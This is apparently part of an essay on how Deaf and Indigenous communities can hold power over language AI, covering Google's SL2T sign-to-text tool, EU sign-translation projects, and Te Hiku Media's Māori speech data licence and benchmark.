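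The opposing view is that the company lacks Deaf people's consent, however accurately the model predicts what they would decide. People have to give consent themselves, and being likely to agree is not the same as agreeing. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking has taken it without permission, even if she would gladly have lent it. Townsend and Lupin suggest that consent arguably requires an intention to consent. They also cite the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of an anxious parent who says, "He promises, don't you Willy?" Willy has not promised until he says so himself, however well the parent knows him.

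Even if the neighbour gets her car back undamaged, it matters that the car is hers and that she can refuse to lend it next time without giving a reason. Deaf people have no such power over the company, which could stop following the model at any time. A binding contract would protect them, but someone with authority from them would have to agree to it on their behalf.

If a model's prediction of what signers would conclude replaces a discussion among them, they miss out on what they would have gained by deciding together. Signers who spend a month arguing about a hospital translation system learn how it works, hear from deaf people unlike themselves, and can defend their conclusion to a hospital manager.

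Deaf people would also miss out on money and credit. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) describes how ideas from marginalised people can spread without any link to those who produced them, and then mainly benefit the powerful. The model would presumably have learned Deaf people's views from Deaf people, yet the company would no longer need to hire any for their judgment. Many would probably mind, since respondents to Atwell and colleagues' survey often objected to profits from the technology going to hearing people.

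The company could ask the model whether Deaf people would accept having their answers predicted instead of being asked. If the model predicts that most would refuse, the company's own rule requires it to start asking people. If the model predicts that most would accept, the company could ask them once and let them withdraw later. It could not rely on the predicted acceptance alone, because it would then be using the model's prediction to justify relying on the model's predictions.

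For small questions, there is a convincing case that nothing is lost if a perfect prediction of people's preferences replaces asking them. Few people want a say in every choice between two equally polite sentences. The case for seeking consent is stronger when a company is deciding whether to sell to hospitals or whose signing an avatar should imitate. Those decisions affect a language that belongs to its signers, who have reason to want the power to refuse.

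In practice, the company could check the model only against Deaf people's own answers. Sooner or later, a Deaf person would reject a prediction, and the company would have to decide whether to keep it. Deaf people could no longer correct the model if the company kept the prediction, and accepting the person's answer instead would require a way for Deaf people to see the predictions and overrule them.

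## Consultation, partnership and leadership

Deaf people can overrule a company only if it has given them some power over its decisions. Projects involve communities in three main ways. In consultation, the developer asks community members for their views but can ignore their answers. In partnership, the two sides share decisions under rules both have accepted, so neither can release the product alone. Under leadership, community members choose the problem and make the final decisions, even if they hire outsiders to do the engineering.

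| Form | Who sets the agenda? | Can the community change a decision? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Developer | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| Partnership | Both, by negotiation | Yes, under the agreed rules | Yes, by withholding agreement |
| Leadership | Community | Yes | Yes |

These categories simplify a scale from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation. Arnstein was writing about federal programmes meant to involve poor residents in plans for their neighbourhoods. The ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents have over the outcome. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or cure residents. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. The top rungs are partnership, delegated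 power (residents hold a majority or a veto) and citizen control. Leadership, as defined here, covers delegated power and citizen control.

Most advisory committees belong on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, because members can advise as much as they like but officials decide whether the advice is feasible. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organised group with enough money to pay them and to hire its own experts.

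"Tokenism" is a harsh word for consultation that improves a product. The ladder ranks participation by how much power people have, and people with little power sometimes still get a good result. A project can also be on different rungs for different decisions, as Google's sign language model shows.

### Who decides about SL2T

SL2T, the model that lets people sign to their phones, began as an idea from Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee at Google. That is more Deaf influence on the agenda than in most sign language projects, but it gives signers outside the company no control over what happens to the model. They might also have chosen a different project first. *Cripping AI* would prioritize sign language dictionaries, wikis and systems that help hearing people learn to sign over translation.

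Signers do not all share that order of priorities. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, surveyed ten ASL signers and 35 machine-learning practitioners. Nine of the signers prioritised real-time translation from signing into speech. Practitioners most often chose sign language understanding, which 57 per cent of them selected, compared with only one signer. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but a Deaf-led agenda would not necessarily drop translation.

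Deaf people also took part in SL2T's later stages. Google DeepMind says it worked with Deaf partners to collect data, ran user studies with Deaf people, and had Deaf experts help assess the technology's impact. The developers worked on accuracy for left-handed signers, who are about a tenth of signers, and for people who sign with one hand while holding the phone in the other. Deaf testers could easily have pointed out both problems, though the company does not say who did.

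The decision to release is harder to assess. SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, a test that Tanzer (2025) introduced. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters translated English sentences into ASL on video, and SL2T, which was not trained on the test, translates the videos back into English. BLEURT, a language model trained on people's ratings of translations, compares each output with the original English sentence and estimates how well it preserves the meaning. Scores mostly fall between 0 and 100, but a score of 70 does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are right. Tanzer also belongs to the team that built SL2T, so the model's developers had a large part in choosing how to measure it.

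In one test sentence, SL2T misread the fingerspelled word "prey" and wrote that a feathered creature "eats grey". It also sometimes gets the tense wrong. Both errors are harmless in a message to a friend, but translating "I took these tablets" as "I take these tablets" could mislead a pharmacist. Somebody has to decide whether a product with such errors is ready, and for which uses, because no benchmark score can show that.

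Google released SL2T for low-stakes communication only, as Glenn (2026) reports in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*. Deaf interviewees in Europe said they would accept AI in similar settings. But the limit is hard to enforce once a clinic receptionist can hold out a phone with the tool on it. On 1 December 2026, less than four months after the launch, Google extended the feature to more Pixel phones and to some Samsung and Motorola models, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*. A committee that wanted to keep the tool out of clinics would need a say over each extension as well as the first release.

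### What Google discloses

Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* describes an April 2026 meeting with 220 participants, most of them Deaf, and a team from Google DeepMind. Among other topics, they discussed who holds power when the technology reaches users. Joseph Murray, the president of the World Federation of the Deaf, said there that disabled people "are not recipients of your wonderful technology" but innovators. He spoke four months before SL2T's release, so he was not judging that system.

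Google's announcement answers only part of the question about power.

| Subject | In the announcement | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | "Many global Deaf organizations" and experts; influence on development priorities | Names, method of selection, pay, voting rules, any power over a release |
| Impact report | Written jointly; covers capabilities and limitations; more to follow for major releases | Whether committee members can publish a disagreement |
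| Data | Over 100,000 hours, more than 50 sign languages, about a quarter ASL; Deaf partners in collection | Where the hours came from, the share with interpreters, the terms for the people who signed |

In *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, Google product manager Yuan (2026) says the company developed the feature "in partnership with the Deaf community". Arnstein's definition of partnership requires agreed rules for sharing decisions. The announcement describes advice, which is consultation rather than partnership.

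The joint report may give the committee more leverage than that label suggests. Google plans to publish one with every major sign language release, and it would be embarrassing if the Deaf organisations refused to sign. This leverage is weaker than a veto, because Google could release the product anyway, and it works only if members feel free to refuse.

Other organisations have been more open about their advisers. Avodah, a company that makes ASL software, named the four members of its advisory council. The British government has a board that advises on British Sign Language, and RNID's *BSL Advisory Board* describes the board as "not a decision-making body".

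Where the data came from also affects who should be on the committee. Researchers at the company had earlier trained translation models partly on YouTube videos, as Zhang, Tanzer and Firat describe in *Scaling Sign Language Translation*. This doesn't show that SL2T's data came from YouTube, but it is a reason to ask. If much of it did, most of the people whose signing was used to train the model never knew about it.

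About three-quarters of the training hours are in sign languages other than ASL. Google DeepMind found that training on many languages together works better than training on one, so ASL users probably benefit from the data of people who sign in other languages. Those signers are still waiting for a version in their own language. They have a good claim to seats on the committee, but the announcement does not show whether they have any.

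### Co-design often starts after the main decision

For years, researchers have argued that communities should do more than advise. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019) called for Deaf involvement and leadership throughout a project, partly out of respect for Deaf ownership of sign languages and partly because signers will not adopt systems that fail to meet their needs.

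Work described as co-design can be much narrower than the term suggests. *Generating Signed Language Instructions in Large-Scale Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes a system that gives instructions in American Sign Language, built with advice from signers at Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Their feedback led the team to resize the text and video, reconsider which information to sign and which to write, and consider how much users had to take in at once. A hearing designer could easily have got these things wrong, but they all concern how the system presents information, so the signers influenced only the interface of a product that others had chosen.

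Kamikubo and colleagues tried co-design at an earlier stage. They paired eight ASL experts with eight machine-learning experts, and the pairs wrote 150 questions that a future project should answer. On recruitment, the ASL experts asked whom to recruit, while the machine-learning experts asked what resources they had. ASL experts also asked why a project should exist and whom it might harm, and one warned that AI could flatten linguistic diversity to the point of "genocide".

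Such questions can influence the agenda because nobody has settled on a product yet. They also expose mistaken assumptions. In the accompanying survey, 60 per cent of the practitioners wrongly believed that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. A developer who believes this may think written English is enough for the consent form, the instructions and the error messages. But the exercise is still consultation, because the developer is free to ignore the questions.

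### EASIER and SignON

In 2018 the European Union announced funding for mobile apps that translate between signed and spoken languages. Applicants had to collaborate with users, but the call already specified what to build. De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen report in *Lessons in co-creation* (2024) that the European Union of the Deaf joined 13 bids because it expected the projects to go ahead with or without it. Two of the bids won funding, EASIER (€4 million) and SignON (€5.6 million), and both projects ran from 2021 to 2023.

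Van Landuyt and Omardeen know both projects first-hand because they worked on them for the organisation. However, their account rests on informal observations, and their employer has an interest in how it comes across.

The organisation turned down some bids, including several for machine translation in broadcasting, which deaf organisations have opposed. Refusing kept its name off those bids but could not prevent the developers from finding another partner. The organisation led the work on user involvement in the two winning projects, neither of which had a deaf academic as principal investigator.

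SignON professed a "strong commitment to the co-creation principle" and held public events with deaf associations, but its plan did not include showing users the technology as it developed. Audiences discussed the idea of a translation app, and hardly any of their feedback reached its developers. EASIER, by contrast, scheduled two rounds of evaluation with users, whose comments helped improve the avatar's mouth movements and the app's layout.

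Some EASIER partners were afraid to show unfinished work because deaf audiences had reacted with hostility to the moving stick figures an earlier project showed them. EASIER's schedule forced its engineers to show what they had anyway. If a team is nervous about criticism, setting a date in the work plan for showing its work will probably do more for participation than a statement of principle.

Deaf users had a real effect on what SignON was for. The original plan included conversations between clients and service providers, and even emergency news if the quality matched a human signer's. The team later limited the project to low-stakes situations, with hotels as the main example, partly because users rejected some of the planned uses and partly because it wanted a coherent demonstration. This is still tokenism on Arnstein's scale, because the team could have refused the change.

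Poor user ratings can also be useful. De Meulder and colleagues suggest that they might persuade the European Commission that it is too early to fund complete translation systems, and that the money should go to components and data. Funders should see users' ratings as well as developers, because they can stop a project when users usually cannot.

### Australian Aboriginal English

Google's project with the University of Western Australia lets community members make certain decisions. The project aims to improve speech recognition for Australian Aboriginal English, which most Indigenous people in Australia speak. This variety grew out of forced contact with English-speaking settlers, and many outsiders mistake it for bad English. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project works.

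An Indigenous Advisory Committee advises on how to collect the recordings. An Indigenous-owned company designed the final prompts, and speakers are paid to record themselves at home. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher and one of the paper's authors, leads the Indigenous research assistants who check every recording and transcript before the project shares them. The assistants erase anything culturally unsafe, such as stories about particular people, places or traumatic events.

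The assistants do more than advise on that decision, because they can remove a recording that an engineer would prefer to keep. Google's announcement of SL2T mentions no comparable power for signers.

The project also develops its transcription rules with community members. Speakers spell "Nyungar" in at least three ways, and some Indigenous Australians deliberately write "Blak", but standard speech recognition forces such words into mainstream English spellings. The project keeps local expressions such as "unna", a tag that speakers add to an utterance.

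It is less clear that Indigenous people set the agenda. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Indigenous people seldom start language technology projects or control their budgets. They also say that researchers know little about what speakers of Australian Aboriginal English want. Some speakers may prefer to switch to standard English with a machine if that is faster. The team could therefore work carefully at every step and still build something that few people use.

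Asking speakers directly may not reveal what they want. Many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive. Some agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without having fully understood the question, which researchers call gratuitous concurrence. A company that asked "Do you approve of this product?" could record approval that people did not mean to give. Researchers have instead used yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling. Yarning takes longer than a survey and doesn't produce percentages, but these drawbacks are less serious than recording false approval.

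### Unpaid work and decoration

Critics of participatory AI object that participants often work for nothing and that companies use them to look accountable. Mona Sloane and colleagues coined the term "participation-washing" for this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that people who supply or label data are already participating through their work, and that projects should recognise and pay them. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can co-opt participation.

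EASIER and SignON partly support the first complaint. EASIER paid the people who evaluated its technology but used volunteers for its first focus groups. SignON did not pay the audiences at its events, and deaf experts sat on both projects' advisory boards without pay. The European Union of the Deaf had to pay for its own interpreters while the bids were being written. Its staff also did work that was not in any plan. They coached a hearing communications team on how to address deaf viewers, and Van Landuyt used personal contacts to help arrange an event in Madrid because no Spanish partner knew the local signing community.

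Projects should budget for advisers' time and access costs from the first meeting. Funders could offer small grants for the bidding stage, when a project has no money of its own. Payment can make advisers reluctant to criticise the company that pays them, so the fee should be fixed in advance and, where possible, come from the funder.

Paying committee members well doesn't ensure that they have any effect. The European Union of the Deaf's presence lent both projects credibility whether or not engineers listened to it. A developer can show that its committee has influence by publishing the committee's powers, the advice it gave and what the developer did in response. Members also need the right to publish their disagreement. If Google did both for SL2T, outsiders could check its claim about influence.

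None of this turns consultation into partnership. A company that wants to claim partnership has to let the committee block something.

### Too few Deaf experts for too many projects

Any arrangement that needs Deaf experts adds to the demands on a small group. In 2018 the European Union of the Deaf had one staff member for project work and took part in 13 bids for a single call. The same person can also fill more than one role. For example, the linguist Julie Hochgesang presents Gallaudet University's position statement *ASL and AI tools* and is one of Avodah's four advisers. This is only one case, but it is consistent with what Deaf researchers say about being in constant demand.

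Ordinary signers also get tired of being consulted. The EASIER and SignON projects ran at the same time and put similar questions to deaf groups in several countries. Some partners thought this wasted participants' time, especially when the technology was crude and every group made the same complaints. Projects could share such findings so that signers need to tell developers only once that an avatar's face looks lifeless. Projects would still have to ask each community about matters specific to its language, such as signs for gender and identity.

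More Deaf researchers would be the lasting remedy. De Meulder and colleagues object that universities hire deaf people as informants, assistants and short-term staff but give the long-term posts to hearing people. Giving deaf people permanent posts would help, as would better knowledge of AI among deaf people. Hearing colleagues can reduce the burden on deaf researchers sooner by taking over the work of arranging access. The signers surveyed by Kamikubo and colleagues named communication as their biggest barrier to working with hearing people, citing scarce interpreters, interpreting of uneven quality and too much reliance on text.

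All this will take years. Meanwhile, Deaf experts' time is best spent deciding which problem to work on, where the data should come from and what conditions a release must meet. A larger group of ordinary signers can rate avatars.

### Who represents a signing community

The people who join committees tend to have education, good written English and free time. They may not know what a deaf cleaner who left school at 14 needs from a phone. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) had to decide how far it could speak for others. Its partners sometimes gave its opinion priority even when several other deaf people were present, because they hoped to avoid past mistakes. But when the partners discussed what a non-binary avatar should look like, EUD declined to answer on behalf of non-binary deaf people. It tried to interview some, but short deadlines sometimes made this impossible.

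It matters who recruits participants. The organisation is mostly white, so it asked an outside group, Saved By The Sign, to find participants from ethnic minorities and lead the discussion. In one round of EASIER's evaluation, the only group known to include non-binary people was the one with a non-binary facilitator. Developers who want to hear from less privileged signers should therefore pay facilitators from those groups and give them time to find participants. They should also protect participants' anonymity. Deleting names isn't enough, because in a small signing community a participant's job and country can be enough to identify them.

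Better recruitment gives a company better evidence, but it doesn't give the participants authority to decide for anyone else. To give someone that authority, a community needs a way to choose and replace its representatives. National deaf associations answer to their members, which is an advantage over advisers picked by a company. The British Deaf Association relies on this when it calls itself the recognised representative body for British Sign Language. But associations don't include everyone, and they also need money. Signly, a sign language technology company, sponsored the European Union of the Deaf's publication on AI. The foreword acknowledges the sponsorship, so readers can take it into account.

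The UK government's advisory board on British Sign Language (BSL) offers another model. The *British Sign Language fourth report* says that the first board had 17 members, mainly BSL users, and served from March 2023 until December 2025, and that the government then appointed a new board through open recruitment. Fixed terms and open applications make it harder for the same few people to keep their seats. But the government still makes the appointments, so the board answers to the body it advises. A technology company could avoid this by letting deaf associations fill some seats and drawing the others by lot from signers who volunteer, with pay and interpreters for all members.

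Representatives can also leave some decisions to individuals. Each person can choose whether to dictate a text message by signing, while representatives concentrate on decisions that affect other signers too, such as whether a hospital may provide the same software instead of an interpreter.

### The cost of waiting

Participation takes time, and people who want a tool have to wait for it. The United States has too few interpreters to meet signers' needs, and Tran, Ladner and Bragg point out in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* that automatic translation could help where no interpreter is available. SL2T's testers told Google that signing was faster and more natural than typing in English. Google chose which comments to report, but these are plausible. A delay of a few months leaves people who find English hard to write struggling with their messages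 for longer.

A veto could also give power to the wrong people. Committee members who write English easily and can book interpreters lose little by waiting for a better product, while a deaf warehouse worker whose employer never books an interpreter may lose a lot. If the committee blocks an optional app that this worker would have used, it has made the choice for them, as a hearing company might have done. If every sign language needed a fully staffed Deaf research team before work began, some small communities would probably never get any tools.

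Participation causes the most delay when it comes late. If signers help choose the problem and the data, much of their work can take place alongside the engineering. If developers wait to involve them until the product is finished, any serious objection means redoing work, and the developers are partly responsible for that delay.

The case for releasing a product quickly is strongest when the product is optional, such as a dictation app. It is weaker for hospitals, because interpreters who lose bookings to a tool released early may find other work and not come back.

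A developer could reflect this difference by giving the community different powers over different uses. If Google wanted to add German Sign Language to SL2T, it could test dictation with a broad group of signers and give a German deaf association, say, three months to raise a serious objection. Without one, the app could go ahead, so an overstretched committee would not hold it up indefinitely. Any sale to hospitals would need the association's explicit consent, and silence would count as a refusal. In both cases, the association would have to publish its reasons so that the warehouse worker could challenge them.

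Google would have to put these powers in a contract, because otherwise it could withdraw them when they became inconvenient. The contract still wouldn't bind a hospital whose staff used the free app on their own phones, so the hospital or the law would have to require an interpreter whenever a patient asked for one.

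## Community control of language data

A contract gives a community power over a product only if the developer signs it. A community that holds recordings the developer needs is in a stronger position because it can withhold them until the terms are acceptable. This is one practical reason for data sovereignty, a people's claim to decide how others collect and use data about them, including their language.

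The Māori claim to control their language data has older roots, in colonial rule. In the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, recalls that after wars in which the British killed thousands of Māori and confiscated their land, colonial officials counted the tribes to track their assimilation. Schools beat children for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and the share of Māori who spoke it eventually fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation.

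### Consent, open licences and the CARE principles

Researchers usually ask each speaker for consent, which protects the speaker, but a recording can also affect people who were never asked. For example, an elder may recite a family's genealogy, and a synthetic voice can influence how learners pronounce a whole dialect. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, adds that large companies can draw conclusions about groups by linking data from many individuals. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Collective decisions can also cover speakers who can no longer be asked, as when the Mohawk project set aside the voices of dead speakers.

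The Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission's *Manatārua Copyright* page explains that the Creative Commons Attribution licence, an open licence, lets anyone copy and adapt the material if they give credit, and nobody may add further restrictions. A company could therefore put openly licensed recordings of te reo into a language course and charge Māori for it. Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, objected to such a plan by the language-learning company Duolingo: "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

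The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, the people the data is about should benefit from its use and govern it. Anyone working with the data is responsible for showing how the work supports those people, whose rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. The alliance meant CARE to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but need not benefit the people it came from.

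Under the CARE principles, a people has continuing authority over data, whereas a consent form usually records one person's decision at one time. But courts will enforce these principles only if a law or contract makes them binding. Te Hiku Media has gone further than most organisations in trying to write such a contract.

### Ten days of recording

Te Hiku Media began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes a 2013 meeting where elders and other native speakers decided the station's digital direction. Te Hiku then built its own website for its archive because uploading the recordings to YouTube or Facebook would have given those companies rights over them.

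The station wanted to transcribe interviews with elders, but few people knew te reo well enough to do it by hand. A speech recogniser could help, but training one required transcribed speech. So Te Hiku asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which learners could do even if they couldn't transcribe an elder.

Te Hiku received funding for the project in 2018. At the start, Mahelona told the Northern Advocate that a good model would need about 200 hours of speech. Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She said Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership.

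The prize surely helped, but a company could offer a bigger one. Te Hiku had also broadcast in te reo for nearly three decades, and many contributors trusted it to look after their voice recordings. For a small language, community control may bring in more data as well as restrict its use.

The first speech recogniser was 86 per cent accurate. Later versions were trained on about 5,000 hours of speech. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports 92 per cent accuracy in te reo and 82 per cent in speech that mixes it with English. NVIDIA supplied the software and has an interest in the result.

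### The terms of the kaitiakitanga licence

Kaitiakitanga means guardianship. Te Hiku Media considers itself the guardian of its recordings, with duties to the people recorded, their ancestors and their descendants. Its kaitiakitanga licence sets conditions for anyone who uses the data or the tools made from them. Te Hiku has written one version for the interface through which other software can use its models (the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*), one for its transcription service (the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*), and another for its pronunciation app, Rongo.

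| Covered | Guardian | Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings held by Te Hiku and tools made from them | Te Hiku | Uses approved under Māori custom that respect the people recorded and return any benefit to them | Open release of Māori data |
| Papa Reo interface | Te Hiku for the interface; whoever submits data for that data | Uses in line with Māori custom and values, under a signed agreement | Surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori datasets, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty |
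| Kaituhi | Te Hiku for the service; whoever uploads a recording for that recording | Transcription, and sharing within the uploader's organisation | Building Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku for recordings that users choose to share | Improving Te Hiku's models, and Māori-led research on pronunciation | Uses that conflict with the licence's values or don't support the language |

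Kukutai lists the prohibited uses for Papa Reo and says the agreement is legally binding. Who decides how a recording is used depends on who its guardian is. A tribe that uploads a meeting to Kaituhi decides whether Te Hiku may learn from the recording, while someone who shares a recording through Rongo gives that decision to Te Hiku. Recordings that users don't share through Rongo stay on their phones.

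Some of the licence's terms, such as the ban on building Māori datasets, are precise enough for a contract, but others are open to interpretation. If people disagree about whether a telephone company's use of te reo respects the speakers, Te Hiku decides. Te Hiku also calls the licence a "living license" that it will change as it sees fit. A guardian needs some discretion because nobody can list every future misuse, but a company about to spend millions on a product will want terms that stay fixed for a few years.

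In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that no organisation other than Te Hiku Media had used the Kaitiakitanga License. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab has made it the default for its Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. The lab needed permission because Te Hiku holds copyright in the licence text. Other communities can write their own licences, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to a practical guide.

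### A lower error rate and worse te reo

Te Hiku's control also affected how good a model had to be before release. The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that this rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as Te Hiku developed its model. It also describes a version that the team refused to release even though its error rate had improved.

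In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce the "wh" in Māori words as "h". They say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (listen), but the spelling stays the same. Earlier models transcribed this pronunciation correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the model to write every "h" sound as the letter h. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from the recording project and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem, and the error rate fell further.

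The new model also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can mark tense. The language specialists would have released it with that fault, since either word made a grammatical sentence, but not with an error that misrepresented how the five iwi speak. An outside linguist could have noticed both errors, but Te Hiku's staff also had the authority to delay the release and answered to the people whose speech the model got wrong.

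### Whisper and 1,381 hours of te reo

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 0.2 per cent of this audio, 1,381 hours, was in te reo. That was over four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave anyone the right to build a model from it and release that model openly (quoted in Willison, 2023, under the same title).

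*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a website that hosts copies of Whisper, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori and retraining the model without te reo. A member replied that nobody but OpenAI could retrain it, because only OpenAI had the training data, and suggested blocking Māori as an output language instead. That would stop the Māori transcriptions but would not remove what the model had learned from the recordings. Mahelona then asked for less, writing that Te Hiku did not want the data, only to know what they were and how OpenAI had obtained them.

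Te Hiku also tested Whisper. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a short summary of the post, Te Hiku's engineers trained the model further on te reo and New Zealand English, and its error rate fell significantly. They still would not use it in a product, because of the ethical implications and the potential harm to Indigenous languages. Their objection was about who had the right to build the model, so more accurate transcription did not resolve it.

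Te Hiku built its speech recognisers with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, yet it won't release its own data openly. This could seem inconsistent, but Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to share their software, and OpenAI has not shown that the people whose speech it collected made a similar choice. Te Hiku also argues that open release mainly helps those with the money and engineers to exploit the data, resources that most Indigenous peoples lack.

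A stronger reply is that some of those 1,381 hours may come from people who put te reo online to reach as many listeners as possible. They might be delighted that a free tool can now transcribe it. Without a list of sources, neither side can tell how many contributors would have objected, so Mahelona's request for one was reasonable.

### A benchmark from the station's archive

Developers often test speech recognisers on FLEURS, a collection of recordings in about 100 languages. Professional translators produced its sentences from English Wikipedia pages. OpenAI used FLEURS to evaluate Whisper but not to train it. The ASL test on which SL2T scored 70 is an extension of FLEURS. In the 2024 Te Hiku paper *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed the Māori part of FLEURS as they would a student's work.

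They found beginners' grammar, misplaced accents on vowels and sentences built on English patterns. For heavy traffic, the translator used "taumaha", which describes physical or emotional weight. The sentences mention Māori people only four times, each time about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Two of the four speakers pronounce te reo poorly, and some misread the text. One said "haehae" (slash) where the sentence had "hiahia" (want), so a speech recogniser that transcribed the spoken word correctly would be marked wrong.

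Te Hiku built its own benchmark, Te Taumata, mostly from its archive.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The most important part has recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned te reo later, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior language expert checked the transcript.

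As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on the oldest speakers, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. It could also mean that the model was adapting too closely to Te Hiku's own recordings, since much of its training data came from the same archive as the Te Taumata benchmark. That overlap gives the model an advantage over Whisper on Te Taumata, which also favours the northern dialect, as the team acknowledges. The translation errors are serious whichever explanation is right.

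Te Hiku keeps its Te Taumata test data private to protect the community's sovereignty over it, which also stops companies from training on the answers. But outsiders cannot check Te Hiku's results, and speakers cannot easily compare products. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* page advertises a word error rate of 3.1 per cent for te reo on FLEURS, which is not directly comparable with Te Hiku's 10 per cent because the two figures come from different tests. Te Hiku could run other companies' recognisers on Te Taumata, as it already does with Whisper, and regularly publish the scores without releasing the recordings.

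### Can a language belong to anyone?

When Te Hiku accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru made the best-known case against the station's position. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru replied that te reo "is not owned by one person, one Iwi or Māori". Taiuru's reasons were that it is an official language, that the government spent just under $99 million on promoting it and Māori culture in its 2018 budget, and that campaigners had fought for everyone to use it. Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but noted that the station had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language.

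In the same post, Taiuru calls voice recognition of te reo colonisation whoever builds it, Māori included. He retells the story of Māui, who trapped his aunt's voice in a calabash, used it to call the wind and refused to give it back. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, later in the post, that nobody can colonise te reo. But both claims count against Te Hiku. If nobody can colonise te reo, Te Hiku doesn't need to protect it from Lionbridge, and if voice recognition is colonisation, so is Te Hiku's own recogniser. By 2023 Taiuru was telling Chandran that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised".

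Separating the language from recordings of it makes these views easier to reconcile. The BBC can refuse to license its archive even though nobody owns English. Similarly, Te Hiku can set terms for recordings that people entrusted to it without claiming to own te reo. Kukutai goes further and writes that the law recognises te reo as a treasure belonging to the Māori people. Even on that view, a sensible guardian of the language would not require a licence from a child who learns it at school.

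If nobody owns te reo Māori, companies don't either. Māori leaders were angry in 2019 when Air New Zealand tried to trademark a logo containing "kia ora", an everyday greeting. Opposing that trademark protects everybody's freedom to use the language without giving any group power over other speakers.

Deciding who should control recordings is harder when the community does not hold them. Suppose a Māori teacher wants to sell recordings of her own voice to Duolingo. Letting an iwi (tribe) forbid the sale would restrict her as well as the company, which seems excessive if she is recording ordinary sentences for learners. The iwi has a better claim if she plans to include genealogies or prayers that others shared with her in confidence. Collective control should be strongest where a recording affects people other than the speaker.

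### Who may act as guardian

Te Hiku answers to five iwi, but te reo has speakers throughout New Zealand. In its benchmark, the Te Hiku team gave priority to progress on the oldest native speakers and accepted slightly worse results for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech. Elders had asked the team to restore the native sound. Duncan and colleagues say that younger speakers and later learners are the people most likely to use the technology. Members of the community can reasonably disagree about this trade-off, and the five iwi cannot settle it for everyone.

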